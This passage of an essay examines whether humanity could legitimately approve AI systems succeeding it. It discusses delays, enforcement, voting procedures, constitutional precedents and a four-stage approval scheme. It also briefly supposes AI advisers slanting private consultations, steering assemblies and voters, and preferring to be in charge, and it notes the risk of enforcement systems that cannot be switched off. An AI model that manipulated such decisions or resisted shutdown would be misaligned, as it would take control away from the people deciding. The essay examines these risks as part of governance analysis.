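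In another interview, MacAskill says that even if people had solved the problem of controlling AI, it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them produce arguments while humans keep making the judgments, or at most have humans transfer decisions to them gradually, perhaps over a very long time. A gradual transfer could end with AI systems succeeding humans, after a wait far longer than any constitution imposes.

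The best-known objection, which the EA Forum entry attributes to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, is that making humanity safe enough to reflect would first require the kind of choices it is supposed to reflect on. Eliminating nearly all existential risk might require a permanent world government, limits on who may leave Earth, or changes to the human mind, any of which could be hard or impossible to undo. Hanson also worries that people might get used to the new order and never end it.

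This objection is convincing against a plan with two clearly separated stages. It is weaker against a narrower plan that postpones only succession, because people can decline to hand over control without first eliminating every danger. However, some of the measures needed to enforce the delay might be permanent.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 online essay, concedes that freezing progress for a thousand years is unrealistic and proposes a shorter period of reflection. It argues that with help from superintelligent AI, people could do the same amount of thinking in a few years. A commenter replies that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against experience, in morality as much as in science.

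The essay's proposal is attractive for decisions about space, but it has a problem when the decision is whether AI should succeed humanity, because the AI advisers would have an interest in the answer. People might also need to build superintelligence before they could reflect on whether to let it replace them, and by then they might have lost the power to refuse. Several AI systems from different developers could check one another's arguments, but they might all prefer to be in charge.

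### Who could enforce a pause?

Governments could enforce a short delay with the same tools as any other limit on AI, such as inspections of data centres and control over the supply of chips. A long delay needs institutions that last, and few have lasted long. A 10,000-year reflection would take more than forty times as long as the United States constitution has existed.

Small risks also add up. If a pause had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40 percent chance of collapsing within fifty years. It would need an annual risk of no more than about one in 95,000 to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A collapse could be worse than an early vote, since the first company to break the rules might bring about succession without anyone's approval. The best delay is therefore probably decades long, unless people get much better at building lasting institutions.

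AI systems could enforce the pause without losing interest or retiring, but as long as humans could switch them off, the pause would still depend on every later government wanting to keep it. Making the systems impossible to switch off would already give up some of the human control that the pause was meant to protect.

A delay also has to be hard to shorten. In Sweden a committee can waive the nine-month rule, which is reasonable when a constitution needs an urgent repair. But for succession, the rule for shortening the delay should be at least as strict as the rule for approving succession. Otherwise a narrow majority could abolish the delay and hold the final vote on the same day.

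### Does waiting have victims?

More than 60 million people die every year, so over 600 million would die during a ten-year gap between two votes. Anyone who thinks succession would bring cures for most diseases can reasonably call some of those people victims of the delay, and no later vote could compensate them.

The relevant number is much smaller than 600 million, though, because AI tools under human control might save many of the same people, and succession would save none of them if it meant human extinction.

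Delay also affects living people unequally. A healthy 20-year-old could wait thirty years for a decision and lose little, but a sick 70-year-old could not. If younger voters chose the delay, they would be imposing its harms mainly on the old.

Some people also count future minds among the victims of delay, because each year of waiting is a year without a flourishing AI civilisation. MacAskill takes this seriously but thinks the loss is small compared with the length of the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up 0.001 percent of that time. On that view, even a small improvement in the chance of choosing well would justify the delay.

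### Can later votes supply the missing consent?

Repeated approval would show that support for succession had outlasted a particular mood or campaign, but not that the people who voted No had agreed. If the same 10 percent of voters refused three times over thirty years, their refusal would be as well established as the majority's approval, and overruling them would be harder to excuse.

The repeated requests that Oregon requires for assisted dying help confirm consent because the same patient makes all of them, about their own life. If the neighbours asked three times for the patient's death, the doctor would still have no permission to act. A series of votes on succession would combine both kinds of request, since each voter would be choosing for themselves and for everyone else.

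A long gap between votes could give a say to some people whom the first vote left out. If the gap were at least eighteen years, every surviving child from the first vote would be an adult by the second. That is a good argument for a gap of about that length, but there would be new children by then, who would also lose their future without having voted. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed if it pre-empts the consent of those who come later. A constitution usually gives later generations some way to amend it, but succession would give them none, even if it were approved twice.

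Later votes can add consent only if people freely change their minds. Some might come to see succession as good for them, while others might grow tired of voting No. Even if opposition fell from 10 percent to 1 percent over several votes, about 58 million adults would still refuse.

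## Who could set up the procedure, and could several be combined?

Someone would first have to set up a global vote on succession, or an elected world parliament to consider it, and write the rules. Whoever did so would also need authority, and no existing body obviously has it.

### Rules that need earlier rules

*The Logic of Legitimacy* (Zurn, 2010) describes a regress that the legal scholar Frank Michelman identified. A vote can give a decision authority only if its rules are fair. People could approve the rules in an earlier vote, but that vote would need fair rules too, and so on without end. Randy Barnett, another legal scholar, found a similar regress in consent. If authority comes from people's consent, whoever first asks for that consent has no authority to demand an answer.

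The boundary problem is one case of this regress. It is fairly mild for succession because everyone alive belongs in the demos, but including everyone does not settle how large a majority is needed or who counts the votes.

Iraq shows how much such rules can matter. In October 2005, 79 percent of voters approved a new constitution, under rules that came from the American-led occupation rather than an earlier vote. The constitution would fail if two thirds of voters in any three of the eighteen provinces rejected it. Voters in two provinces did so by wide margins, but in a third, Nineveh, only 55 percent voted no. If a simple majority in three provinces had been enough to block the constitution, it would have failed.

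### Constituent power

One way to stop the regress is to say that a people can found political institutions without prior legal authority. This is called constituent power. Emmanuel Sieyès, a French priest and revolutionary, claimed it in 1789 for the commoners, against the nobility and clergy. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with constituted powers, such as parliaments and courts, which get their authority from the people who founded them and cannot rewrite their own mandates.

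This locates authority in the right place, but a people can act only if somebody organises it, and the organisers may then claim to speak for everyone. Colón-Ríos points out that voters in a constitutional referendum normally just confirm or veto what others have written. He thinks they have more control when they vote twice, first to commission a constitution, perhaps with conditions, and then to judge whether the drafters respected those conditions. Humanity could similarly vote on the rules for a succession decision long before it voted on succession. Someone would still have to set the rules for that earlier vote, but its organisers would have less power over the final result.

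It is also unclear whether humanity counts as a people in this sense. Niesen argues in *Constituent power in global constitutionalism* that constituent power can extend beyond the nation state. His main example is the European Union, where he thinks this power has shifted from the member states to individuals, who hold it as citizens of both their own countries and the Union. But the world has far fewer shared institutions to build on than the European Union, which had decades of them.

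Even if humanity has constituent power, succession would be a strange use of it. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, an article on constitutional authority, quotes Colón-Ríos's view that a regime's democratic legitimacy depends on its "susceptibility to democratic re-constitution". This means people must be able to remake the regime, which they could not do after succession. A defender could reply that a sovereign people may give up its power for good, but this requires constituent power to have no limits, and the recent books reviewed in *Why Constituent Power?* treat it as potentially subject to norms.

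### Nine states instead of thirteen

The US Constitution came from an illegal use of this power. The country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, allowed changes only if Congress agreed and every state legislature confirmed them (Article XIII, reprinted in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*). In 1787 delegates from twelve of the thirteen states met in Philadelphia and wrote a replacement that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. *The Founding Revisited* (Klarman 2011) explains that this broke both requirements, because the changes had not come from Congress and did not need every state's approval. *The Illegality of the Constitution* (Kay) quotes the delegate Edmund Randolph, who thought there were "great seasons" when people with limited powers could justifiably exceed them.

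James Madison defended the nine-state rule in *Federalist No. 43* (1788). He wrote that requiring unanimity would have left everyone's essential interests to "the caprice or corruption of a single member". In *Federalist No. 40*, he recalled that a majority in a state with one sixtieth of the population had recently blocked a measure that the other twelve states supported. He also appealed to necessity and self-preservation. His more legal argument was that the Articles resembled a treaty, that a breach by one party releases the others, and that the states had committed many breaches.

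Madison's reasoning was good enough for a constitution that bound only the states that ratified it. Two states had not ratified it when the new government began work in 1789, and in principle they could have stayed out, but nobody could opt out of succession. Self-preservation is also an awkward argument for replacing humanity, unless people would almost certainly die out otherwise. And any founder in a hurry can claim necessity, including an AI company that says there is no time to consult anyone.

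Madison believed that only "the express authority of the people" could make the constitution valid, which is why elected conventions ratified it instead of state legislatures. But his idea of the people left out the enslaved, who were about 18 percent of the population, and nearly all women.

### Accepting it afterwards

Many people now think later generations corrected much of this. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and gave women the vote nationally in 1920, using the constitution's own amendment procedure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a flawed founding can be redeemed only if what follows is, in the long run, a "self-correcting learning process".

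Zurn uses this idea to escape the regress. The regress depends on treating legitimacy as a threshold that an institution crosses at one moment, so that a fault at the start spoils everything after it. He treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which people judge by how an institution has corrected itself so far and whether it is likely to continue. On this view, the constitutions that Germany and Japan adopted under occupation could become more legitimate over decades of democratic government.

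Later acceptance is not always voluntary, though. Rhode Island, which had sent nobody to Philadelphia, rejected the US Constitution in 1788 by 2,714 votes to 238, but many supporters boycotted the vote. It ratified in May 1790 by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to ban trade with the state, according to Constituting America's *Rhode Island*.

Succession could not become legitimate in this way. If humans died out, nobody would be left to accept it. If they survived under AI rule, they might say they were content, but they would have no power to change the arrangement if they weren't, and the AI systems would have influenced what they knew. Approval from the AI systems would show only that the beneficiaries were satisfied.

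The founders of a world institution could instead let it practise on reversible decisions for fifty years. This might correct the faults in its founding before the question of succession came up. But a record of reversible decisions would be weak evidence of how it would handle an irreversible one.

### The question, the options and the date

The founder, or whoever the founder appoints, would also have some control over the outcome. In the veto core example, an organiser could stop a large minority from blocking succession by adding more versions of it to the ballot. The order of voting can matter just as much. Suppose the world divides into three equal groups:

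| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Refuse forever | Postpone | Succession |
| Undecided | Postpone | Succession | Refuse forever |
| People who want it settled | Succession | Refuse forever | Postpone |

Two thirds of voters prefer refusal to postponement, two thirds prefer postponement to succession, and two thirds prefer succession to refusal. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. If the organiser first pits refusal against postponement and then puts the winner against succession, succession wins. If the first vote is between succession and postponement, permanent refusal wins, and if it is between succession and refusal, postponement wins. The same voters, voting sincerely, can therefore produce any of the three results, depending on the order of the votes.

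Leaving out an option can also decide the result. In 1999 Australians voted on whether to become a republic with a president chosen by parliament. Polls suggested that more people wanted a republic than wanted to keep the monarchy, but many republicans wanted to elect the president directly. The ballot did not offer that option, and 55 percent voted no.

The organiser's choice of date can turn a minority view into a majority. Suppose support for succession averages 45 percent, with a standard deviation of five points from year to year. In a year chosen at random, support has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding half. If each year is independent, an organiser who can choose the best of ten years has about an 82 percent chance of finding a majority.

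People without a stake in the outcome should therefore make these decisions early. In Iraq, less than two weeks before the vote, parliament reinterpreted the blocking rule to require "no" votes from two thirds of registered voters rather than two thirds of those who voted. It reversed the change after the UN objected.

### Asking through the companies' own models

Landemore's August 2026 proposal in Noema would have AI companies use their models to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. It relies on these companies because almost nobody without a stake in AI could reach billions of people quickly. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users for their assistants, and Google reports more than 900 million.

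The models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Where time allowed, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and referendums, and a global assembly could amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore wants the UN to convene that assembly so that the companies do not own the process. The result would not be binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

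The quickest stage is technically plausible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. It is less certain that the companies would be willing. Anthropic wrote the next constitution for its model with a small internal team and some outside experts. Landemore, who advised an earlier OpenAI programme on public input, says that programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

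She concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative. The three assistants would reach only about a third of humanity, even if nobody used more than one of them, and people who never go online would be missing. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and tended to understate the world's moral differences. A summary written by the models might therefore misreport even the participants' views.

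The companies' conflict of interest is harder to fix. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which might leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all of the models. On succession, the companies would be using their models to ask people whether to hand power to similar systems. These conversations would be private, and a slight slant repeated across a billion of them could be very hard to detect. It would be safer for the companies to show everyone an identical question and send the answers to independent counters, but this would remove the conversation that makes the proposal attractive.

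Landemore's proposal is about rules for AI. People could revise those rules, so a flawed consultation is much better than none. For succession, a consultation might help to discover objections, but the companies should have no part in counting consent.

### What a double majority does

Landemore's proposal combines several procedures in the hope that each will make up for what the others lack. The best-tested combination is the double majority.

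Switzerland can change its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of its cantons agree. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters supported making Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. The proposal failed because it won only 8½ of the 23 cantonal votes (six small cantons have half a vote each). In the cantonal count, a voter in Uri has roughly forty times as much weight as one in Zürich.

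In Australia, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment before it goes to a referendum, where it needs a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. Australians have voted on 45 amendments and approved eight, the most recent in 1977. That year, 62 percent of voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament together, but the proposal failed because it won majorities in only three states.

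However, most of Australia's defeated proposals would have failed even without the state requirement, since 32 of the 37 did not win a national majority. The state requirement stopped the other five, which reduced the number of successful amendments from 13 to eight. An extra requirement can block a change but can never help one pass.

If the double-majority rule were applied to 193 countries, just over half the voters in each of the 97 least populous could block a change, though they would be only about 1.7 percent of the world's voters. For succession, this bias against change is mostly welcome, because a failed vote leaves the question open. But a double majority protects countries better than it protects people, since nearly half the voters in every country could still have succession imposed on them.

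### An illustration in four stages

The following sequence is only an illustration. It assumes that there is a worldwide ban on building AI systems that could replace humanity, and that the ban stays in force unless all four stages end in approval.

First, a citizens' assembly of 1,000 people considers the possible forms of succession. It either rejects them all or writes a ballot question about one of them and sets the date of the vote. This keeps companies and governments from controlling the question. Whoever organises the lottery and picks the expert witnesses still has influence, and resembling the public does not give the members a right to decide for everyone.

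Every state must then ratify a treaty that adopts the question and commits the state to hold a free vote and respect the result. Ratification gives the vote a legal basis and prevents foreigners from forcing the decision on any state. But unelected rulers would be consenting on behalf of most of humanity, and supporters of succession could bribe or coerce some governments.

The next stage is a worldwide vote. A simple double majority, of people and of countries, would be dangerous because autocracies could supply both majorities by themselves. The illustration therefore requires yes votes from more than half of all the world's adults, and a majority in at least two thirds of countries, so at least 28 of the 87 countries that V-Dem classes as democracies would have to agree. This stage takes the final decision away from governments and prevents a few populous countries from overruling the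 rest. It does not make voting free in autocracies, give children a vote or win the consent of those who vote no.

After at least eighteen years, the whole procedure is repeated with a new assembly, new ratifications and another vote. The new assembly can reject the original text but cannot change it, since any change would restart the sequence. Repetition guards against decisions made in a passing mood and gives a vote to people who were children during the first round. It does little to prevent errors whose cause persists, and the same minority may refuse again.

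The four stages are also less independent than they look. A government that controls how its people vote can secure both ratification and a majority in the national vote. Persuasive AI systems could influence the assembly, the governments and the voters. Freer elections in a dozen large countries would probably do more good than adding a fifth stage.

Someone would still have to set up the sequence. A worldwide vote to authorise it decades earlier would be closer to Colón-Ríos's idea of a people that commissions its own founders, but people whom nobody had authorised would still have to write the rules for that vote.

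### If development continues in the meantime

When a Swiss constitutional amendment fails, the old constitution stays in force. AI has no such stable default. If companies keep building more capable systems while the assembly meets and parliaments debate ratification, a deadlock leaves the outcome to whichever company moves fastest rather than preserving human control.

The vetoes would then restrain only those who asked for permission. Even if Tuvalu refused to ratify, someone at a data centre in another country could still hand over control of its future. Each extra stage would also make it more tempting to avoid the procedure, because a company that applied might wait decades while a competitor went ahead. If the chance of someone handing over control without permission were 2 percent each year, the chance of it happening during a twenty-year procedure would be about one in three.

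The ban therefore has to come before the procedure. It must cover building dangerous systems as well as the final handover, and it needs inspectors and governments willing to act on what the inspectors find. The United States and China would both have to enforce it at home, including against their own projects. If either refused, the other would have a strong reason to stop complying.

Madison's argument that one party's breach releases the others would be especially dangerous here. The Vienna Convention keeps a version of it for treaties such as disarmament agreements, where one party's cheating radically changes the position of all the others. A single violation could then entitle every country to suspend the ban for itself, just when the ban was most needed. The parties could agree in advance to respond to cheating with joint sanctions and closer inspections, and to keep the ban in force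 among themselves while they deal with the cheat.
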